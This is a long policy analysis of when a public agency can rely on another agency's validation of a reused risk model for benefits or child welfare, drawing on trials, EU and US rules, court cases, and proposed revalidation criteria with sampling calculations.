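No randomised trial of Allegheny's tool is available for comparison. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes analyses of trends before and after the launch, and calls these methods less robust than a randomised trial. Other changes accompanied the launch, so the tool's effect is harder to isolate. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found no significant change in how consistently staff treated different age or racial groups, but probably had too few cases to detect one. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced differences between Black and White children in investigations and removals. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote an earlier version of that study.

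Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large western county where, by accident, the software showed the score to morning teams but not to afternoon teams. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports. It also shifted some investigations to a less intrusive type. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk reports and faded over time.

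| County | When staff saw the score | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | While screening reports | Before and after launch | Smaller racial gaps |
| Douglas | After a preliminary decision | Random choice of teams | Few changed decisions |
| Probably Larimer | Before deliberation | Random choice of families | Same number of investigations, fewer injury admissions |
| Unnamed western county | In morning meetings only | Morning and afternoon teams | Fewer low-risk investigations at first |

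The second Colorado trial showed the score earlier and had a better result, but the table can't establish that the earlier timing was the cause. The models, families and outcomes also differed, and the Douglas trial could have missed a real benefit. Still, the same kind of score plainly did not produce one standard response. The effect in the western county faded, so a favourable result from an agency's first months may not last, even if the model stays accurate.

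### Criticism and the chance to object

Some critics reject the tools however accurate they are. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), based on research with affected people, argues against the current models and calls for work with communities that goes beyond designing algorithms for agencies. Others see Allegheny's tool as more surveillance of poor families, or fear that a county short of money will one day base its decisions on the score alone.

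The county replies that the tool complements staff rather than replacing them, and that investigators never see the score. Its human services director, Dalton, conceded to StateScoop that the data contain biases but said the tools help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone". Rittenhouse's results support this claim for racial bias.

That reply applies to the tool as staff use it. For the second Colorado county, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did on their own, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to those groups more than staff did with the score. An agency that reduces its staff's role therefore can't rely on evidence of fair treatment from such a county.

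Douglas relied on Allegheny's ethics report instead of commissioning its own. Allegheny's response to that report covers nine issues, including consent, stigma and racial disparity, but not whether families can see or contest their scores. In the second Colorado county, families that the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they can't point out if their record contains someone else's history.

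For benefits, the speed of correction can matter as much as the false positive rate. Suppose an agency suspends payment on the 800 correct claims that the model wrongly flags. If claimants can clear up the problem in two days, their payments are delayed by a total of 1,600 days. If it takes six weeks, as it might when the agency doesn't tell them which fact caused the flag, the total is 33,600 days. The false positive rate is 10 percent in both cases. An agency that never hears objections is also less likely to discover errors in its records.

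### When the format changes a language model's answer

With a language model, the way staff write up a case becomes part of the input. Two agencies may record the same facts, one in a form with fixed fields and the other in a caseworker's narrative. A conventional risk model uses only the fields its developers selected, but a language model processes the whole write-up, and details that should make no difference may affect its output.

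Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, call a model's behaviour portable if it depends only on the facts that matter to the decision. In their example, a loan decision should depend on the applicant's income, credit history and debt, but not on the tone of the applicant's story. Evaluators ordinarily test a model on a limited set of prompts and assume that the results also hold for other descriptions of the same problem.

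To test that assumption, they write many versions of one decision problem, changing the framing and style but not the stakes. They vary the relevant facts, collect the language model's repeated choices in some of the versions, and fit a simple statistical model that predicts those choices from the facts alone. They then compare how well this statistical model predicts choices in a version they held back with how well one fitted directly to that version does. If behaviour is portable, the two should predict equally well.

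Total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, measures the gap between the locally fitted model and the one fitted to the other versions. The two models can differ by at most this distance on any score with the same range. If the locally fitted model predicts 90 percent of choices correctly and the distance is 0.15, the other model must predict at least 75 percent correctly.

Dong and colleagues tested five language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on seven economic tasks, such as dividing money or choosing between lotteries. Patterns learned in one setting often predicted behaviour less well in another. Asking a model to reason step by step helped on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, did better than the others. None of the tasks involved a public agency, and far stronger models are now available, so the size of the losses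 is a poor guide to how a current system would perform, but the same method can be used to test one.

A receiving agency could adapt the test by writing the same 200 cases in both agencies' formats and running each version several times, since a language model may answer differently even when the input is the same. If the flag changes between formats more often than between repeated runs of the same format, the source agency's error rates don't cover the new format. Stable answers would not show that the model is right, because a model that flagged every claim would also be perfectly portable. Dong and colleagues prove that a model that always makes the best choice must be portable, provided there is only one best choice, but the reverse does not hold.

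## What law and official guidance require of the receiving agency

Few rules mention reused models, so the receiving agency has to work out under each rule whether the source agency's test counts towards its own duties or whether it must test the model again. Often the earlier test counts, but only if the two agencies are alike in a way that the rule defines vaguely.

### Data from the right setting

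The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, who develops it and puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A source agency that built its own model is a provider, and a receiving agency that takes the model over unchanged is normally a deployer. The heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency that uses a fraud score only to select claims for checking would take a risk in arguing that the score isn't high-risk, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people.

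Article 10(4) requires the provider's data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that the system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. A test done elsewhere therefore counts towards this presumption if its data reflect the receiving agency's setting. But the Act gives no way to decide whether, for example, Rotterdam's records reflect the setting in Groningen, which has the same benefit law but different claimants and a different job market.

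The presumption depends on where the data came from, not on how well the model did. Totta Data Lab trained and tested Nissewaard's model on the town's own records, so the model would probably have qualified, although it gave different outcomes for the same input. (The Act has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.)

How the provider words the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, also affects which agencies it can supply and what data it needs. If the purpose is "social assistance in Rotterdam", the provider needs data that suit Rotterdam. A provider that writes "municipal social assistance in the Netherlands" can supply every Dutch municipality, but its data must account for the relevant differences between them. A receiving agency should read the stated purpose before any test results.

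### When the receiving agency becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

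A municipality that retrains a fraud model on its own claims may well become a provider, unless the original provider planned for local retraining. An agency that instructs a general-purpose language model to judge benefit claims may also become one. But an agency that installs a frozen model for its stated purpose remains a deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, but no provision expressly requires it to measure error rates on its own claims. The Act therefore requires least of the agency whose model has had no contact with local data, which could lead a small municipality to choose a frozen model.

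In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave some help to agencies that do become providers. The original provider must now give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it technical access for testing and validation. Authorities can fine an original provider that refuses. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a vendor of general-purpose software can avoid the duty by stating this in its terms.

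An agency that only deploys a frozen model has no right to this access. It is entitled to instructions for use, which must include the accuracy found in testing and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. If it wants to run its own tests, it should write access into the contract.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to check whether a model treats groups equally, which may require sensitive data such as claimants' ethnicity. Article 4a now lets deployers of high-risk systems process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not suffice. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else, so the agency cannot send them to the vendor. It can instead get the model's scores from the vendor and compare the groups itself. The article does not require deployers to check for bias.

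### Reusing a rights assessment "in similar cases"

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must usually assess the effects on fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* gives the six parts of this assessment:

- the agency's procedure;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks to those groups;
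- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", but doesn't define "similar". The deployer may use the provider's assessment or a "previously conducted" one, which could mean the deployer's own or another agency's.

Even on the generous reading, the receiving agency can copy little of the assessment, because most of the six parts describe that agency and its claimants. The risks, for example, depend on what the agency does after the system flags a case. As deployer, the agency must also update any part that changes while it uses the system and send the assessment's results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

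None of the six parts requires error rates. An agency has to take the provider's information into account, but it could complete the assessment without scoring a single local claim. The Omnibus allows the agency to refer to its privacy impact assessment for duties it has already met there, which avoids duplicate paperwork but does not replace a technical test. Nissewaard had a privacy assessment, but only a separate investigation by TNO found that the model's output was unstable.

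### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
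| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply too |

The exemption for older systems can also cover new copies of them. Under Article 111(2), a system already in service on the starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, if one unit was lawfully in service by then, other units of the same type and model are exempt too. Suppose one city starts using a fraud model in June 2027 and a second city installs an identical copy in 2029. The second city would apparently have no high-risk duties until August 2030, not even the rights assessment. It would lose the exemption if it changed the design significantly to suit its own claimants.

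The recital seems to be written for physical products. A medical scanner may work much the same after it moves to another hospital, but a fraud model can perform very differently in a new city even if nobody changes it. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind courts, so a court might decide differently about software that moves between agencies. Until the new rules apply, authorities must rely mainly on older law, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it questioned five municipalities about the scorecard.

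### American federal agencies

Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. It covers federal bodies such as the Department of Justice, but not the state and county agencies that used the tools in California, Illinois and Colorado. It gives claimants no rights of their own.

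The memorandum requires agencies to share custom-developed models, including the weights, across the federal government unless law, security, a contract or a risk to their own operations prevents it. Agencies must also reuse existing resources, including "assessments of AI performance". Where possible, they should streamline approvals for uses that are closely related in context and have "substantially similar risk profiles". An agency can therefore give some weight to another agency's tests, but OMB sets no rule for how much.

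Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that detecting fraud in government services can have such an effect. Before deployment, the agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, for example by sending the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back.

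That option suits a receiving agency well. It could send 500 claims it has already investigated, keep the outcomes to itself, and calculate the error rates from the returned scores. A vendor that had the outcomes could tune the model to those claims. But the memorandum doesn't specify that the test cases must come from the receiving agency, so an official could argue that the source agency's test already reflects real-world outcomes.

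There are several ways around the requirements:

- **Contesting the label.** An official can document why a listed use is not high-impact after all, for instance because staff make the real decision. Lekstroom's municipalities defended their scorecard in much the same way.
- **Running a pilot.** Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. They must apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out when possible, which is hard to imagine in fraud detection.
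- **Obtaining a waiver.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

The first route may exempt the most uses. The memorandum lists pre-employment screening among its presumed high-impact uses. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the federal personnel office considers AI that helps evaluate applicants unlikely to need the stricter treatment.

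Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. OMB's list of memoranda shows no replacement for M-25-21 through late June 2026. OMB's later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for large language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

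### Banks that use vendor models

In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, United States bank supervisors told banks to check a vendor's model against their own outcomes. The letter did not apply to benefits agencies, but it was a useful comparison for them. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text says that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, and that a bank extending a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis. For vendor models, good practice includes understanding the design, development data and performance, having someone inside or outside the bank validate the product, and continuing to compare its output with real outcomes. The text no longer explicitly mentions the bank's own outcomes. The bank should also justify and evaluate any changes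 it makes to suit its business, and should validate the model even if the code is secret.

The guidance is also weaker than these principles suggest. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple spreadsheet arithmetic. An agency that copied its definition of a model into its own policy might exempt a tool like the Dutch scorecard, a spreadsheet that added up points.

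### Two courts on borrowed instruments

Courts have dealt with borrowed instruments under much more general law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required future reports containing such scores to carry a written warning for judges. Among other things, the warning must state that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and that nobody had completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin. The court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

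The missing study matters because COMPAS reports a rank from 1 to 10 relative to a comparison group. If defendants in Wisconsin generally score higher than that group, an 8 could be ordinary in Wisconsin. A warning can make a judge more cautious, but without local figures the judge can't tell whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The law required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty because it had known for years that the tools might not be valid for Indigenous prisoners and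 had kept using them without checking.

Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate, and the court did not find that they were. It also rejected his constitutional claims. The ruling rested on a particular statute and concerned groups within one prison system, not a move between agencies. But its reasoning would apply to a receiving agency that has a similar duty of accuracy and good reason to doubt a model's results for its own claimants. Such an agency would have to investigate under *Ewert*, whereas the approach in *Loomis* would allow it to disclose the gap and continue.

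### Australia and the Royal Statistical Society

Australia's technical standard for government AI comes closer to treating a model's move to another agency as a reason to evaluate it again. Under Statement 23, agencies must choose techniques for validating a trained model and evaluate the model against its "training boundaries", with changes in context or operational setting among the things to consider. They must also test for bias, including in groups that combine several characteristics, such as migrant women. The standard leaves agencies to decide which changes matter and what result is good enough.

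The Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body for statisticians, issued the statement *AI is Statistics* on 2 March 2026. According to Jafta and colleagues, the Society calls for evidence about AI systems that is statistically grounded and tested under distribution shift, meaning on data that differ from the development data. They quote its warning that a single accuracy figure without measures of uncertainty or robustness "can give a misleading picture of reliability". Nissewaard's eight hits out of ten would be an example. The Society also wants regulators to have enough statistical expertise to judge the evidence they receive. The statement has no legal force, but a receiving agency could write the Society's demands into a contract.

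### How similar is similar enough?

None of these texts gives an agency a way to measure whether it is similar enough to another agency to rely on that agency's test. The AI Act doesn't define "similar cases", and OMB doesn't explain when risk profiles are "substantially similar". OMB comes closest with its definition of a "significant modification", which can include a change in the context of use if the change meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. This is the right idea, but an agency often can't know whether an earlier evaluation is misleading until it has some outcomes of its own.

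Whether two agencies are similar enough also depends on which guarantee the receiving agency wants to keep. If they have the same law, forms and procedures but different base rates, the model may keep its error rates but not its precision. An official comparing written descriptions would probably still call the agencies similar, and a rule based only on whether two cases are similar would miss this difference.

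The receiving agency itself first judges whether its use is similar enough to the original for it to rely on earlier results, and it saves work by deciding that it is. The authority that receives a rights assessment in Europe, or the independent reviewer in an American agency, could object, but neither has a standard to apply. Lawmakers have good reason not to set a single numerical threshold, since the same rules cover border control, hiring and benefits. Regulators could still require an agency to state what it compared, which differences it found and which earlier results it therefore relies on.

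The European Commission could do some of this in its guidelines on the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, the guidelines must cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and the Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. It could explain when data suit a new setting and when a move changes a system's purpose. The required list omits Article 27, on rights assessments, but the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must produce a questionnaire for those assessments and could include a question about similarity. Until they do, an agency has to set its own standard, for example by adopting a statistical test of similarity before it sees the results.

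## Criteria for revalidating a reused model

Without an official measure of similarity, a receiving agency has to judge each guarantee separately. For a frozen model, what it can keep depends on how the two agencies differ:

| Guarantee | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Changed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Can be recomputed, if the source agency tested every local type of claim | Survives, if label shift holds exactly | Must be tested again, on local outcomes | Survives, if inputs and outcomes stay the same |
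| Calibration | Survives, if the scores were right for every type of claim | Can be recomputed, if the agency can estimate its base rate | Must be tested again, on local outcomes | Survives, if inputs and outcomes stay the same |
| Error rates at a threshold | Can be recomputed, if the source agency tested every local type of claim | Survives, if the threshold stays the same | Must be tested again, on local outcomes | Survives, if inputs and outcomes stay the same |
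| Equality between groups | Can be recomputed, if the source data record each claimant's group | Survives for error rates, if label shift holds within each group | Must be tested again, for each group | Must be tested again, on the claims that staff actually check |
| Beneficial effect | Can be recomputed, if a trial reported the effect for each type of claim | Can be recomputed, if a trial reported effects separately for correct and incorrect claims | Must be tested again, in a local trial | Must be tested again, in a local trial |

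Each column covers the case where nothing else has changed. If the mix of claims and the base rate both differ, and neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the difference, the concept shift column applies. An agency cannot rule out concept shift from files without outcomes, so "survives" and "can be recomputed" are forecasts that the agency still has to check.

The bottom row rarely helps, because few developers have run a trial of their model's effect. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

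### Nine criteria, cheapest first

The agency can check the first four criteria using only documents and existing files. The fifth uses live claims but has no effect on claimants. Most unsuitable models should therefore fail before the agency investigates anyone.

| Criterion | Continue only if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the original test and reproduce it | A rerun gives the same scores and counts | Synthesis |
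| 2. Compare the legal definitions of the outcome and each input | The outcome means the same, and no influential input is missing or different | Synthesis |
| 3. Check overlap | The source agency tested at least 100 claims of every common local type | Published method |
| 4. Recompute expected performance | At least one plausible forecast is good enough | Published method |
| 5. Do a shadow run | Live scores and inputs match those from old files | Published guidance |
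| 6. Investigate a random sample as well as flagged claims | Precision and detection rate exceed minimums that the agency set in advance | Published guidance |
| 7. Set the threshold and test group equality locally | Differences between groups stay within a limit that the agency set in advance | Published guidance |
| 8. Run a pilot with a comparison group | Decisions are better with the score than without it by a fixed end date | Published guidance |
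| 9. Monitor the model and set an expiry date | The agency repeats criteria 6 and 7 before that date | Monitoring: published guidance. Expiry date: synthesis |

"Synthesis" marks a criterion based on cases such as Nissewaard and Illinois instead of published guidance. The order, the stop rules and the numerical limits are all synthesis. An agency can choose other limits if it does so before seeing any results. If it can't meet a condition, it should stop until it has fixed the problem.

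### Documents and old files

To reproduce the original test, the new agency needs the exact model version, the test claims with their outcomes, and the original counts. If the source agency is not allowed to share the claims, it can rerun the test and send the totals. Nissewaard's model would have failed this check because it gave different outcomes for the same input.

A reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which researchers cut into short segments. If segments from the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the model may do well by relying on traits of that person, and repeating the test will give the same inflated result. The same problem can arise with benefits data when a household files a claim every year. Because the receiving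 agency's households are all new to the model, the source agency should have put all of each household's claims in either the training data or the test data. It should also not have used the test claims to choose between models.

The agency should compare definitions before it calculates anything, because reweighting can't correct for a term the two agencies define differently. For each input, it can write down the legal definition, who enters the fact, when it becomes available and how often the field is blank. If the agency doesn't record an input, it can ask the source agency to repeat the test with that field left empty. A fall in the detection rate from 80 to 50 percent would mean the model needs that input. For the outcome, the agency should ask for counts by type of violation, because a label like Rotterdam's also covers honest mistakes.

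For the overlap check, a type of claim is common if it makes up at least 5 percent of the receiving agency's work. If the model's accuracy on that type is 80 percent, 100 test examples are enough to estimate it to within about 8 points. The receiving agency can leave any type that falls short unscored and continue with the rest. Once local outcomes are available, it can also report performance separately for claims that closely resemble the source agency's and claims that don't, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* proposes for patients.

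The agency can then recompute the model's expected performance by reweighting, but should do so under more than one assumption. In the earlier example, the model flags 1,140 of the agency's 10,000 claims. If only the mix of claims differs from the source agency's, and the scores were right for every type of claim, about 60 percent of the flagged claims should be incorrect. If only the base rate differs, the figure is 14 percent. Both forecasts come from the same local files, but investigating 50 flagged claims would be enough to tell them apart, since the agency would expect to find about 30 incorrect claims in the first case and 7 in the second.

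Recomputing can therefore justify rejecting a model early, but not approving one. If even the most favourable plausible forecast is too low, the agency should stop. If only some of the plausible forecasts are too low, it needs data on local outcomes.

### The shadow run

Medical researchers call a shadow run a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists what hospitals can learn from one, including how the system performs locally, which thresholds to use and whether it fits the daily workflow. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict complications after abdominal surgery, adds that a silent trial can show whether data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would have to handle.

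Old files can hide such problems because an archived claim contains everything that arrived before the agency closed it, whereas a live claim may have blanks because an employer hasn't replied yet. Suppose the model flagged 11.4 percent of the old files, and a three-month shadow run covers 2,500 live claims. Chance alone could move the share of live claims flagged by about 1.2 points in either direction. The agency should look for a cause if the share falls outside that range, or if an important input is blank more often than in the old files.

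Little guidance exists on how to conduct such a run. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 that met its criteria, and researchers varied widely in how they described and justified them. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some of these trials used measures with no clinical value. The researchers want silent trials to be a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

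The choice of outcome can also make a shadow run misleading. *The silent trial* tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds and counted a patient as a true case if surgery followed, but surgery also depends on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. An agency would have the same problem if it counted every reduced benefit as an incorrect claim, including reductions that claimants later overturned on appeal.

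### How many claims to investigate

A shadow run fully tests the model only if the agency finds out which claims were incorrect. The shadow run is also the best time to find out, because the scores haven't yet influenced anyone. Investigators should receive a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen claims without knowing which is which, since they may otherwise look harder at the flagged ones.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) draws on Rotterdam's model and advises municipalities to combine risk profiles with random samples. This is meant to prevent the feedback loops that arise when an agency learns only from the people it already suspects.

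The number of investigations depends on what the agency wants to know. For a rate p and n cases, the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

An agency can measure precision by checking only a few hundred flagged claims. If precision is 14 percent, checking 290 flagged claims gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points. If the agency requires a precision of at least 10 percent, finding 41 incorrect claims among the 290 would be just enough to show that the model meets the requirement.

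Estimating the detection rate requires far more investigations, because n counts only incorrect claims, which are rare. At a base rate of 2 percent, 10,000 random investigations yield about 200 incorrect claims, which is enough to estimate a detection rate of 80 percent only to within 5.5 percentage points. In this example, 10,000 investigations would mean investigating every claim for a year.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a simple risk profile to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that random checks found unlawful use among 3.6 percent of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8 percent of 293 in 2017. Among students selected with the help of the risk profile, the rate was 38.9 percent in 2014 and 35.3 percent in 2019, so the selection process clearly did better than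 chance.

However, the samples were too small to show much about the profile. The 2014 sample estimated the base rate to within 2 percentage points but contained only about 14 unlawful cases, so an estimated detection rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of 21 percentage points. Algorithm Audit found insufficient statistical support for two of the profile's three criteria, age and type of education, but noted that a larger sample could change those findings. It also found no added value in using six risk categories instead of two.

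An agency needs far fewer investigations to test whether the detection rate meets a minimum than to measure the rate exactly. Suppose the flagged claims contain 160 incorrect ones, and the agency wants to detect at least half of all incorrect claims. It can investigate 600 randomly chosen unflagged claims and accept the model if no more than five are incorrect. A model that detected only half would pass less than 5 percent of the time, and one that detected 80 percent would pass about 94 percent of the time. Including the 290 flagged claims, the agency would investigate 890 claims instead of 10,000.

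### Sampling by score band

If the agency does need a precise detection rate, it can lower the cost by sampling some scores more heavily than others. A model that ranks well puts most of the incorrect claims it misses just below the threshold, so a purely random sample spends most of its investigations on low-scoring claims that are almost all correct. The table shows a more efficient division for a larger agency with the same rates and 100,000 claims:

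| Score | Claims | Incorrect claims | Investigations | Claims represented by each investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and above (flagged) | 11,400 | 1,600 | 1,050 | 11 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 10,120 | 320 | 1,850 | 5 |
| Below 0.20 | 78,480 | 80 | 2,650 | 30 |

The agency multiplies each incorrect claim it finds by the number in the last column and adds up the results. With 5,550 investigations, it gets the same 5.5-point margin as with 10,000 random ones, and it investigates about 4,500 fewer people whose claims are correct. If the model ranks badly, the estimate is still unbiased because the agency knows each claim's chance of selection, but the saving in investigations disappears. The estimate is also sensitive to the lowest band, where the agency would expect to find only about three incorrect claims. Finding two more would lower the estimated detection rate from 80 to 77 percent.

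The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tested a similar approach on its own data. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year for audit, sampling different kinds of taxpayer at different rates. The IRS uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that selects other returns for audit.

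The researchers simulated several ways of choosing 600 audits a year from the random audits of 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered the most money, $43.6 million, but the resulting estimates of average underpayment were off by 16.4 percent. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced this bias to 6.1 percent and still recovered $41.3 million.

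Sampling by risk band recovered $41.5 million with almost no bias. About 38 percent of these audits led to no meaningful change in the tax owed, compared with 53 percent of purely random audits. However, the estimates varied about twice as much between simulations as with purely random audits. An agency that samples by band should therefore set a minimum number of investigations for every band.

### The local threshold and equality between groups

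After correcting the threshold for its own base rate, the agency should consider how many claims its staff can check. If it uses local outcomes to choose the threshold, it needs different local outcomes to test that choice. Otherwise it will overestimate how well the threshold will work, because it picked the one that did best on the same sample.

When incorrect claims are rare, an agency can compare false positive rates between groups with relatively few checks, because nearly all unflagged claims are correct. In the example, 980 of the flagged claims are correct. The false positive rate is 10.0 percent if the model missed no incorrect claims and 10.5 percent if it missed 500, so the agency can estimate it almost entirely from the flagged claims. If two groups have 5,000 claims each and the agency checks 290 flagged claims from each, it can estimate both false positive rates to within about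 1 point. Detection rates are much harder to compare, because even with 100 incorrect claims from each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points.

The agency should test whom its staff investigate as well as whom the model flags. At DUO, staff manually chose students for home visits after the profile had scored them. In 2014, students whose registered address was at zero distance from their parents' address had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit thinks the likely cause is that work instructions told staff to look for students living near their parents, even though the risk score already included that distance.

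DUO had no data on students' origins, so it couldn't check for unequal treatment on its own. The national statistics office later supplied figures for an *Addendum* to the audit. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when their risk scores were low. Other agencies could ask their statistics office for similar figures.

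### The pilot and the expiry date

Even an accurate model may not improve on what staff already do, so the agency should compare the model with current practice. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* calls such comparisons essential before hospitals rely on a model. The agency can randomly assign households to be handled with or without the score, which avoids the problem in Douglas County, where a family could move between teams. It should record delayed payments and successful objections as well as errors found.

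*AI as an intervention* warns that randomised trials are expensive, and they are also slow when the improvement is small. Suppose staff currently find an error in 10 percent of their investigations, and the score would raise this to 14 percent. The agency would need about 1,030 investigations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 600 investigations a year, that would take more than three years. If the score doubled the rate from 7 to 14 percent, 300 in each group would be enough.

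The pilot needs an end date. El Aazani and colleagues find it worrying that systems run for years as a "pilot" while becoming an important part of a municipality's work. If the results are no better than the comparison group's by the end date, the agency should stop using the score.

A model that passes revalidation can still deteriorate. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. None of the systems kept the performance it had shown in validation, even though nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Calibration often declined before ranking did. Missing inputs and late data gave an early warning without outcome data, which is useful for agencies because an investigation can take months.

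The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers monitoring in its 2021 framework, *Artificial Intelligence*. HSToday reports that GAO asks agencies to decide in advance how much change in the data and the model they will accept. The framework also covers "porting AI systems from one application space to another", according to INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*.

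With an expiry date, a model stops being used unless someone has tested it again, whereas monitoring alone lets it keep running when nobody acts. Municipalities could keep using the Dutch scorecard for two decades without a test. A year is a reasonable period, but the approval should end sooner if the law, the application form or the vendor's model changes. The agency investigates flagged claims anyway, so most of the cost of a yearly retest comes from investigating the 600 unflagged ones.

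### Recurring local validation in medicine

Several of these criteria resemble a proposal by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly. The hospital would start with historical data, then run the model in silent mode, and then adjust it using the data collected. They argue that even a small amount of local data can help.

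One example is a sepsis model made by the software company Epic and used by hundreds of American hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* summarises a test at one large academic hospital, where the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. After criticism of the model's local performance, Epic announced that it would adjust the model to each hospital's patients.

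Youssef and colleagues expect the most trouble from inputs that reflect how a hospital works rather than the patient's biology. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Their concern applies even more to benefits models, because administrative processes produce almost every input.

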